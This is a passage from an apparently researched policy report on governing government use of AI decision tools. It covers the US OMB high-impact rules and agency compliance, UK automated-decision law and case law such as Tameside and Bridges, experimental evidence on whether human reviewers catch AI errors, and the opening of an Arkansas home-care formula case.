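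This presumption is weaker than it looks because it covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision in one of the listed areas. An official can rebut it by denying that the AI is a principal basis. The 2024 rules may have been stricter on this point. Brookings describes them as covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, while Das and colleagues describe a definition that already required AI to be a principal basis. The 2024 memo probably contained both phrases, with the broader one in its list of presumed uses and the other in its general definition.

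Agencies also read the phrase "principal basis" differently. Brookings compared two branches of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took a tool out of the high-impact category if its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept such tools in the category while noting that their output was not the sole basis for any decision. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the memo makes consistency harder to achieve by leaving more to each agency.

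### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact system, an agency must:

1. Test it before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions. An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model can send it queries and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. This covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
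3. Monitor it in use, with periodic human review where feasible, to catch unexpected harm or a drop in performance.
4. Train its operators to interpret the output and act on it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

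The independent reviewer comes from inside the agency and, unlike a Canadian department, the agency does not have to publish the assessment.

None of the seven practices requires an agency to tell people that it used AI on their case, or to explain the output to them. A person refused a benefit may well have a right of appeal already, and the agency can adapt that process to satisfy the sixth practice. But an appellant who doesn't know about the model is unlikely to ask whether it misread the file. The 2024 inventory questionnaire included questions on how agencies gave people notice, whether people could choose a human instead, and what the agency had done about uneven performance across demographic groups. Das and colleagues show that the 2025 questionnaire dropped all three.

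The memo requires "appropriate mitigations" when monitoring finds a problem, but it does not require agencies to reopen the decisions they made before they noticed it.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

A pilot is exempt from the practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must track the pilot centrally and still apply the practices where practicable. When possible, it must also let people who may interact with the system opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. People may therefore get more notice of a pilot than of the finished system.

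The memo does not define "limited", so a pilot that affects thousands of people might still qualify, whereas Canada's Directive covers even small pilots.

The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular system. To do so, the officer must assess that system's risks and find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary. Agencies have hardly used the power. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) looked at about 20 agencies' compliance plans and found none that reported granting a waiver.

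If a high-impact system does not comply and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using the AI part of it. As written, this requirement is stronger than anything in Canada's Directive because it applies to systems already in use.

### A rule that only the government can enforce

M-24-10 lasted just over a year. Congress required some federal guidance of this kind in the AI in Government Act of 2020, and a later statute requires the inventories. But OMB wrote the test and the seven practices, and it can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. An agency deciding whether to spend a year on a thorough assessment has to consider that the next memo may not require one.

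People outside government probably cannot enforce the memo. OMB says in a footnote that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Under the same footnote, the rest of the memo stays in force if a court blocks part of it, so OMB evidently thought a lawsuit was possible. As in Canada, someone harmed by a decision could still challenge the decision itself and offer a missing assessment as evidence of carelessness.

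That leaves oversight to OMB, which can review agencies' compliance, and to the agencies' own Chief AI Officers. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a study of the earlier rules, found that 89% of the publicly named officers also held another main post, such as Chief Information Officer. Such an officer may be checking systems they were also responsible for delivering.

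### What happened on 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to put the seven practices in place for each high-impact system or stop using it. FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave one of the clearest accounts. It filled in nine fields on risk practices for 90 deployed high-impact systems, including tools that help staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four other systems back to pre-deployment or retired them. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short, but did not say how many systems that was. NASA said it had removed uses that did not comply and had proper safeguards on its one high-impact system, although its inventory listed that system's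 independent review as unfinished. The State Department retired a high-impact pilot and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact systems.

Agencies kept some systems in use but changed their labels. The Energy Department changed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These changes may well be correct. An office assistant, for example, should rarely be a principal basis for anything important. But an agency that makes this change no longer has to carry out the practices required for high-impact systems, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding those practices.

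The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security published no update and did not respond to FedScoop. Justice and Homeland Security matter a lot here because they run much of the government's law enforcement AI. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

DHS posted its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The department had generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact systems. It had also moved an ICE licence-plate tool, operational since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers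 without giving a reason and deleted risk information it had previously published. DHS upgraded one airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

ICE also retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019. The tool gave people living in the community during their immigration cases a score from one to five, with higher scores for those who seemed more likely to abscond. In its 2025 inventory entry, DHS acknowledged that a wrong score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient, and listed an appeal as precluded by law. DHS gave FedScoop no reason for retiring the tool, so it is unclear whether M-25-21 influenced the decision. The memo does not require ICE to review the seven years of scores it had already produced.

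The deadline seems to have had some effect. The VA withdrew four systems and documented 90, and it might have done neither without a deadline. But other agencies missed it, and high-impact systems at DHS apparently ran for months without the documented safeguards required for their use. The memo sets no penalty for noncompliance.

### Following the same systems from year to year

OMB's inventory files had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The 2025 increase was 69%. Some news reports said the number had doubled, presumably because they used an earlier 2024 count. Das and colleagues had to match entries across years to find out what had happened to individual systems, which was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often rename their systems.

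They first linked entries within the same agency whose titles matched exactly or nearly so. For the rest, they calculated a similarity score weighted 72% on the title, 20% on the description and 8% on the office. An algorithm proposed the best set of one-to-one pairs, and the lead author reviewed the stronger candidates by hand. For example, "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" passed with a score of 0.51, but "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" did not pass with a score of 0.48. The procedure produced 1,332 pairs for 2024 and 2025, of which only 170 depended on the manual review. It probably missed systems whose names or descriptions had changed a lot.

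The table shows how agencies reclassified the matched systems for which they had given a clear answer in 2024.

| Label in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | Not high-impact | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights- or safety-impacting (272) | 228 | 16 | 28 | 0 |
| Neither (1,045) | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

About one in six systems (44 of the 272) left the top category. Brookings used a simpler match, by agency and name, and found that 85% of systems kept the high-impact label and 32 were downgraded. Most systems stayed in the top category, and the total number in it rose from 351 to 445.

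The reasons agencies gave are more worrying. Agencies had to give a written justification for moving a system to the middle category, but not for moving one straight to "not high-impact", and 18 of the 28 systems that went straight there had none. The written justifications were often generic. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which restates the definition, for all 32 of its entries in the middle category. Its PATTERN tool, which estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, appeared twice in 2025, once as high-impact and once not, because two offices had judged it differently.

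Das and colleagues also found that only 18.1% of deployed high-impact systems, about 41 of 227, had established training for their operators. The memo requires human oversight, and an official who has not learned how a system fails is poorly placed to overrule it. The Justice Department listed the training as in progress in every entry, and the VA left the question blank in all of its entries.

The study used OMB's consolidated files as of April 2026, but the VA updated its own inventory after the deadline. In the OMB file, 94 VA systems had no answer about potential impacts. The VA later documented 90 systems and withdrew four, so these are almost certainly the same 94. Without the VA, about 31% of deployed high-impact systems had established training. If all 90 of the VA's new answers reported established training, and no other agency's answers changed, the overall figure would be about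 59%. The 18.1% figure therefore fairly describes the public record in April but probably understates actual training.

In 2024 the VA answered a question about personal information for nearly all of its matched systems that had to answer it, but in 2025 it left that question blank for all 159. The later update filled in fields about risk practices, so the answers about personal information may still be missing.

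Even a complete entry is of limited help to the public. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) objects that descriptions are typically a sentence long and that few people would ever come across them. The 2025 inventory also no longer included a question about whether a system could act without direct human involvement.

### The argument that rules delay adoption

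*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019) makes the general case against piling up procedure. Bagley, a law professor, notes that Republicans who want less regulation have proposed hearings, studies and court review for new rules, expecting these to slow agencies down, and that Democrats oppose the proposals for the same reason. But if new procedures would obstruct agencies, existing ones presumably do too, so Bagley finds it odd that so few people on the left want to remove any.

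Bagley thinks this reluctance comes from the beliefs that strict procedures make powerful agencies legitimate and stop special interests from capturing them. He accepts that procedures can help with both but considers the benefits overstated, and argues that people also judge a government by whether it achieves their common goals. Procedure favours whoever benefits from the status quo. Congress and the president could still restrain agencies if some procedures were removed.

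Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, applies a related argument to AI in her essay *AI Meets the Cascade of Rigidity*. She argues that rules about AI grow more rigid as they pass down a bureaucracy. She is concerned with state capacity, a government's ability to achieve its policy goals.

This could happen under M-25-21, which requires an agency to offer a way to give feedback "where appropriate". A cautious department might turn that into a duty to consult the public on every system, and a bureau within it might add a standard survey to its checklist. The survey could then need OMB approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can take six to nine months, according to Brookings. People who could benefit from the system would have to wait, even though nobody had broken a rule or made an unreasonable decision.

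Bagley was writing mainly about procedures that the law imposes and courts enforce. M-25-21 is milder, because a Chief AI Officer can waive its practices and a company that dislikes a system probably cannot use the memo to block it. His argument also relies on Congress and the president to oversee agencies, which they can do only if they know which systems an agency runs and what those systems do. Inventories and impact assessments are supposed to provide that information. And showing that procedures have drawbacks does not tell us which ones to drop. An appeal for someone who has lost a benefit, for example, is more worth keeping than a nine-month wait to approve a survey.

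Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on these practices since March 2024 and that the Trump administration had kept many of them. In his view, a lack of safeguards raises the risk of failed projects, wasted money and harm to the public. Brookings argues that openness about safeguards might speed up adoption, since public distrust slows it.

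There is some evidence for Pahlka's cascade. The Energy Department obtained a waiver from independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the memo did not require the review because the tool was not classed as high-impact. As the requirement moved down the hierarchy, it seems to have expanded from risky systems to a search tool. The Justice Department's repeated sentence suggests that rules can also loosen on the way down, so that staff paste in standard text instead of thinking about each system. Whether rules tighten or loosen probably depends on the office.

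### Weighing the evidence on delay

The inventory grew fivefold in two years, with one or the other memo in force for most of that time. Growth was also rapid in some of the places where the rules should constrain AI use most. DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact systems, reported nearly 37% more AI uses in January 2026 than in July 2025, according to FedScoop (2026). ICE was using a translation tool for immigration interviews in June 2025, about a year before the public inventory listed it as deployed. There is little visible sign that the rules were a serious obstacle there.

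In the 2025 compliance plans that FedScoop read, agencies commonly said that poor data, inadequate computing infrastructure, a shortage of skilled staff and limited resources held them back. Some also cited rules. The Energy Department blamed slow approvals under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, and the Transportation Department mentioned its security and compliance processes. These are mostly general information technology rules that are older than the AI memos. Agencies might hesitate to criticize OMB's AI policy in plans they have to submit to OMB, but under M-25-21 they are asked to find and remove barriers to AI, so they had an unusually good opportunity to complain.

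Earlier rules cannot have caused much delay if agencies did not follow them. Congress's audit office, GAO, reported in December 2023 that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, while 12 had met only some and one was exempt. Stanford HAI found a significant improvement under M-24-10, with 55 agencies publishing compliance plans. Its finding about part-time Chief AI Officers does not settle whether the rules slow agencies down, because an official with two jobs may take months to approve a system or may approve it without much scrutiny.

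Brookings found that five large agencies account for more than half of the 2025 entries. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, midsize ones 48 and small ones five. This fits the view that money and skilled staff matter most, since the large agencies also have many of the high-impact systems and so face most of the extra duties. But it could also fit the claim that the rules delay adoption. Learning the rules and appointing a Chief AI Officer takes effort even for an agency with few systems, and a small agency may decide that its first system isn't worth the trouble. The memo's requirements are somewhat lighter for small agencies, which do not need a governance board or a published strategy, but these agencies may still face more work per system.

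Counting entries can't settle any of this. One entry may describe a tool that a single office uses and another a model that affects millions of people, and some agencies listed the same tool several times. OMB's instructions changed between releases, so part of the growth is better reporting. Stricter enforcement of the inventory rule would also raise the count. A project that staff abandoned at the idea stage because the paperwork looked too daunting may never appear. Nobody knows whether the rules held down the total of 3,611, which might have been, say, 5,000 without them.

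A better test would compare how long similar projects took with and without the high-impact label. Of the 543 matched systems that were in development in 2024, 75 were deployed a year later, 51 were in a pilot, 128 had been retired and 269 were still in development. Das and colleagues do not break these figures down by impact label, but they plan to publish their linked data, which would be a good starting point for the comparison.

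For now, the VA's four withdrawn systems are the strongest evidence that M-25-21 stopped AI that was already in use. Whether withdrawing them was a loss depends on how well they worked, which the VA would have to disclose. The evidence suggests that the AI rules themselves cause a modest delay at most, and that security approvals, procurement and paperwork rules that apply to government technology generally cause a longer one.

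### Who builds the systems

The inventories also record whether an agency built a system itself, used a contractor or did both. Das and colleagues give the shares among entries where agencies had to answer this question. The last two columns show the shares recalculated without blanks and other unusable answers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2024, answers only | 2025, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 31.8% | 34.1% | 40% | 35% |
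| Contractor | 35.3% | 37.3% | 45% | 38% |
| Both | 11.7% | 26.1% | 15% | 27% |

The published shares for purely in-house, purely contracted and joint work all rose, which was possible only because blank answers fell from about one in five to under 3%. With blanks excluded, the purely in-house and purely contracted shares fell, and the joint share nearly doubled. Contractors had some part in about 60% of systems in 2024 and 65% in 2025, while the share involving agency staff rose from about 55% to 62%. Either increase, quoted alone, could be used to suggest a shift towards that group.

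Following the same systems does not resolve this. Among 425 matched systems with answers in both years, the share with some in-house work rose from 60% to 77%. Most of these systems were not rebuilt in a year, so much of the increase probably comes from the questionnaire's reworded options and its new option for products bought from a vendor. The figures also do not separate high-impact systems from the rest, which would be necessary to test whether agencies are contracting out work to avoid the rules. Even a clear rise in contracting could have other causes, such as the offers several AI companies made in 2025 to supply their models to agencies for $1 or less.

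Agencies gain little by hiring a contractor to avoid M-25-21's duties, because the memo also covers AI that others develop or use on an agency's behalf. Off-the-shelf products may be a more tempting way to avoid them. In 2025 OMB moved common commercial uses of AI, such as summarizing long reports, into a separate file where each agency states only whether it uses AI for a task. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot. If an official relied on Copilot's summary of a medical file to refuse a claim, the high-impact rules would still apply, but the separate file would not show this use.

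## Britain's law on human involvement in AI-assisted decisions

British data protection law gives people special safeguards against an important decision only if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The American "principal basis" test depends on how much the AI contributed, and Canada requires a human decision-maker for its riskier systems. The British test depends mainly on what the official did. If the official was meaningfully involved, the safeguards do not apply, and the person affected has to rely on older rules of public law, chiefly the decision-maker's duty to make reasonable inquiries.

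### What changed in February 2026

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) is the version of the EU's privacy law that Britain kept after leaving the Union. Its old Article 22 restricted decisions made entirely by machine that had legal or similarly significant effects. Data Protection People's *How the Data (Use and Access) Act Is Changing Data Protection Law* lists three exceptions: the person consented, UK law permitted the decision, or a contract with the person made it necessary. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

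A public body or company can now automate most significant decisions about people if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The legislation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires measures that let the person:

- receive information about the decision;
- make representations about it;
- obtain human intervention;
- contest it.

Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation can automate a decision that uses such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision has a basis in law or a contract and also serves a substantial public interest. A disability benefit claim would normally fall under these rules because it contains medical evidence.

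The change is probably smaller for government than for business. Departments could already use the exception for decisions permitted by law, and the Social Security Act 1998 had long allowed a computer to make benefit decisions.

The new text also defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22D allows a minister to make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of case count as having meaningful involvement. A minister could presumably declare a quick review sufficient for student visas, even though a department of the same government issues them.

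The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes the human reviewer's role in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer must examine the case before the decision takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result. Reviewers must do this for every decision, so spot checks are not enough. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did. According to the ICO (2026), a code of practice on AI and automated decisions was still forthcoming on 13 November.

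In the ICO's view, software that only applies a simple rule that a person has set is not making a decision of its own. Software that applies hard-coded benefit rules may therefore fall outside the safeguards, much as it can fall outside the Canadian and American rules.

### One visa refusal, issued in two ways

Suppose an accountant in Lagos applies for a visa to attend her sister's wedding in Leeds. A model compares her bank statements and travel history with past applications. It recommends refusal because of a large recent deposit, which came from selling her car.

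If the system sends the refusal by itself, Article 22C applies. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, has to give her information about the decision and a way to respond. She can send the receipt for the car and ask for an official to review the case. If that official reviews it properly, she could get her visa without hiring a lawyer.

If an official reads the recommendation, looks through the applicant's bank statements and signs the same refusal, Article 22C does not apply. The applicant keeps any rights she already had under immigration law and the common law.

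| | Refusal issued automatically | Refusal signed after meaningful review |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the decision | Required by Article 22C | Only what other rules on reasons and personal data require |
| Chance to respond | Required by Article 22C | Only as far as immigration rules or procedural fairness require |
| Review by a person | On request | No new right, since a person has already decided |
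| Way to contest the result | Required by Article 22C | Any existing review or appeal |
| Judicial review | Available | Available |

It is reasonable to give fewer extra rights to someone whose case an official has already considered. The problem arises when an official signs a refusal after twenty seconds without opening the applicant's bank statements. The refusal is probably a solely automated decision in law, so the applicant should have all four safeguards. But the Home Office will have an official's name on record and will not offer her any of the safeguards in its letter. To claim them, she would have to show how the official spent those twenty seconds, and only the department has the logs.

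The rule also gives departments an incentive to have someone sign off on decisions, because this takes fewer resources than a system for hearing objections. Departments save the most by making the review as quick as it can be while still counting as meaningful.

### What the official has to find out

When a human makes the decision, the main protection against a bad AI recommendation may be the duty to take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. This duty dates from a dispute over schools in Tameside. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensives, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. Teachers threatened not to help select the pupils, and the education secretary, doubting that the council could manage the selection in time, ordered it to carry out the original plan.

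The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the education secretary in 1976. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without them.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the *Tameside* duty applies to AI recommendations. An official who relies on one needs to know the facts of the case, and someone must also have made reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much inquiry is reasonable depends on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the output. In the visa case, the Home Office might have to find out how often the model misreads one-off deposits.

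Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the existing legal test is strict enough and suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that no new test is needed, because once an official relies substantially on a score, information about the score's reliability may become central to whether the decision is rational.

It is hard to prove that a public authority did not investigate enough before making a decision. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case (2014), about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that how far to investigate is mainly the authority's decision. A judge cannot intervene merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. The claimant has to show that no reasonable authority could have believed it knew enough.

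Claimants sometimes manage this, and *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* (Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce, 2023) lists successful cases in planning, homelessness, tax and asylum housing. Birmingham City Council lost one of these cases in 2021 because it had moved to take over a woman's property without inspecting the inside or requiring documents on whether anyone lived there. Judges have also accepted that the duty can cover an authority's failure to collect data about a whole system. In the paper's example of this, however, the court refused the claimant permission to proceed, and the judge called the standard "a necessarily high test for a claimant".

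Huq's argument therefore seems strongest against a department that never tested its model, much like a council that never looked inside the house. It is weaker if the department tested the model's overall accuracy but not its accuracy for self-employed people or recent car sellers. If specialists elsewhere in the department had studied the test results, a challenge on the ground that the official who signed had not personally read them would probably fail.

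The accountant would also need evidence. She may not know that a model was involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, reports that people are often unaware of AI that affects them. Once she starts a judicial review, the government's duty of candour requires it to disclose the relevant facts, but she needs some grounds to start one. Facts that emerge after the decision help her only if the department should have known them at the time, so an audit that exposes the model's errors a year later may not help. If she wins, the department usually has to decide again, and it could still refuse her after better inquiries. Other applicants whom the model misjudged would still have to bring their own claims.

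The Home Office's asylum tools show how such a case might go. One summarises interview transcripts and another searches policy documents, while officials decide the claims. In an evaluation of a pilot, published in 2025, the department found about 9% of the summaries faulty enough to remove. A refused asylum seeker could cite the evaluation as proof that officials needed to check the transcript, while the department could cite it as proof that it had made its inquiries. In October 2026 the digital rights charity Open Rights Group called for the tools' suspension, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

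### What *Bridges* required of the police

A claimant who suspects discrimination has an easier route. Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions. Software called NeoFace Watch compared faces in the crowd with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If it reported a match, a person, usually a police officer, looked at both images before deciding whether to act. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on any watchlist, sued after being near the cameras twice.

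Bridges lost in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds the next year, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales Press Summary* (2020). The judges found that officers had too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because the force had assumed that the scanning did not infringe privacy rights. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate, by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

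Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the judges noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) presents the case as an answer to whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. After *Bridges*, the government has to test it. This is a large advantage over a *Tameside* claim, in which the claimant must show that the inquiries were irrationally thin. But the equality duty covers only protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability, so it does not help someone whose case a model gets wrong because she sold a car.

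A police force must check facial recognition software for bias even if the manufacturer withholds the information needed to do so, as it did in the Bridges case. *Bridges v South Wales Police* (Goulding, 2021), a presentation by a lawyer at Liberty, which supported Bridges, lists as a lesson that authorities cannot rely on a lack of evidence. A force buying facial recognition should therefore get test data or a right to test before it signs the contract. If the supplier refuses, the force can commission its own tests or buy something else, but it cannot pass the duty to the supplier.

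The police also pointed to the officer who checked each match. The lower court had described this check as a possible "fail-safe" against bias, in a passage quoted in the full judgment, *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*. The Court of Appeal did not think the check was enough, because the police had a duty to investigate whether the software was biased, and because people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces.

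The ruling came more than two and a half years after Bridges was first scanned, and the remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully. A lawsuit can work faster if the government gives in. In the same month, August 2020, the Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green groups, before a judicial review brought by campaigners reached a hearing.

### Do human reviewers catch errors?

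The accountant loses her Article 22C rights when an official reviews and signs her refusal, so it matters to her how often officials notice that a machine is wrong.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the system, and then to submit that evidence for public review.

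Some of the support for this view comes from a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also discusses. Participants read the case files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and predicted what the defendants would do if released. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they were poor at judging their own accuracy or the algorithm's.

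Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found more reassuring results in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants made a hypothetical personnel decision with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert, but the civil servants in the third did not show this pattern. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them unusually careful.

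These results offer limited reassurance because the experiments compared deference to a machine with deference to a person. Officials who accept bad advice equally from both show no automation bias by this measure, but applicants still get wrong decisions.

Whether an experiment finds automation bias seems to depend a great deal on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend. All four that found none used experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs. Three other studies of experts doing familiar work did find the bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. The survey's categories add up to ten positive studies, not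 nine, so its count is slightly off. These results suggest that many laboratory studies overstate the problem for a trained caseworker with enough time, though perhaps not for one with a heavy caseload and a tight deadline.

### Newer AI models and real casework

Experts can still go wrong when the advice is fluent and usually correct. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, and those who saw the unaltered advice scored 85%. The sample is small, but the effect is large given that all the doctors had been trained in AI and taught that such models make mistakes.

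The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. Many government case systems make officials likely to leave mistakes uncorrected too, because they can accept a recommendation with one click but have to write a paragraph to reject it.

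Telling reviewers to do their own research may not solve this. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers from an AI that they knew was usually but not always right. In the second, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after searching online, even when the answers were wrong. A more promising approach, tested in the first study, was to show people arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on the questions the AI had got wrong, though it gave no overall advantage.

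The best evidence that human review can work comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff on a child abuse hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The study examined real decisions rather than an experiment. In a later study of the same hotline, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared four years of decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, and the staff reduced it to 9%. It was less clear whether their decisions were also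 more accurate.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So as models improve, a reviewer who sees only what the model sees will probably correct fewer errors and introduce more.

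### When review works

Unlike most experimental participants, the hotline staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could form a view that did not depend on the score. The visa officer would be in a similar position if she could telephone the applicant and ask about the deposit. If she sees only the model's summary of the file, she has little basis for disagreeing with it.

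Experience of the actual task also helps, as does a system in which rejecting a recommendation takes no more effort than accepting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second, which fits the evidence fairly well. Explanations can help with particular faults. The parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer.

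The ICO's criteria cover some of these conditions, notably training, access to the relevant data and the authority to change a decision, but they do not mention time. They also concern what reviewers are able to do, so a department could meet them without knowing whether its reviewers catch errors.

The department cannot use officials' rate of agreement with the system to tell whether their review reduces errors. For example, a model might make 1,000 recommendations to grant or refuse, of which 60 are wrong, and a reviewer might override 30. If 24 of those 30 were wrong, the reviewer would fix 24 errors and introduce six, leaving 42. A reviewer who overrode 30 at random would fix about two and introduce 28, leaving about 86, which is more than the model made alone. Both reviewers would agree with the model 97% of the time.

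A department could test whether its officials notice a model's mistakes by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong to their queue, and stopping those cases before any letter goes out. If the officials missed nearly all of them, a claimant would have a good argument that the officials' involvement was not meaningful and that Article 22C applied after all. That may discourage departments from running the test. On Huq's reading of *Tameside*, though, a department that relies heavily on a model and has never run such a check might struggle to show that it made reasonable inquiries.

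## Benefit algorithms struck down in court: Arkansas and South Africa

British law relies on an official who can disagree with the machine. Arkansas took that power away from its nurses in 2016, when it began using a formula to set the hours of home care for disabled people. People harmed by the formula sued and won, and the judge objected to how the state had adopted it. In South Africa, software vets millions of grant applicants every month without an official looking at each case. People harmed by these checks also won in court, where the judge objected to the checks' effects on people.

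### How a formula replaced nurses' judgment

Arkansas pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people dress, bathe and eat, so they can stay out of nursing homes. The money comes from Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people with low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse assessed each person and used her judgment to set their weekly hours of care.

That January the state merged two older programmes into one, ARChoices, and adopted a method called Resource Utilization Groups. Federal officials had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. The new method had three steps:

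1. An assessor recorded the person's diagnoses and her answers to standard questions about her needs.
2. The software used them to place her in a group, or tier.
3. The tier determined her hours, and the nurse could not change them.

Before the change, younger disabled people could receive up to 56 hours a week and older people up to 48. Afterwards, most people were limited to fewer than 40, with more for those who needed a breathing machine or intravenous feeding. In a tier system, one answer can also move a person across a boundary and change her care for a year, even if her needs are almost the same as those of someone on the other side.

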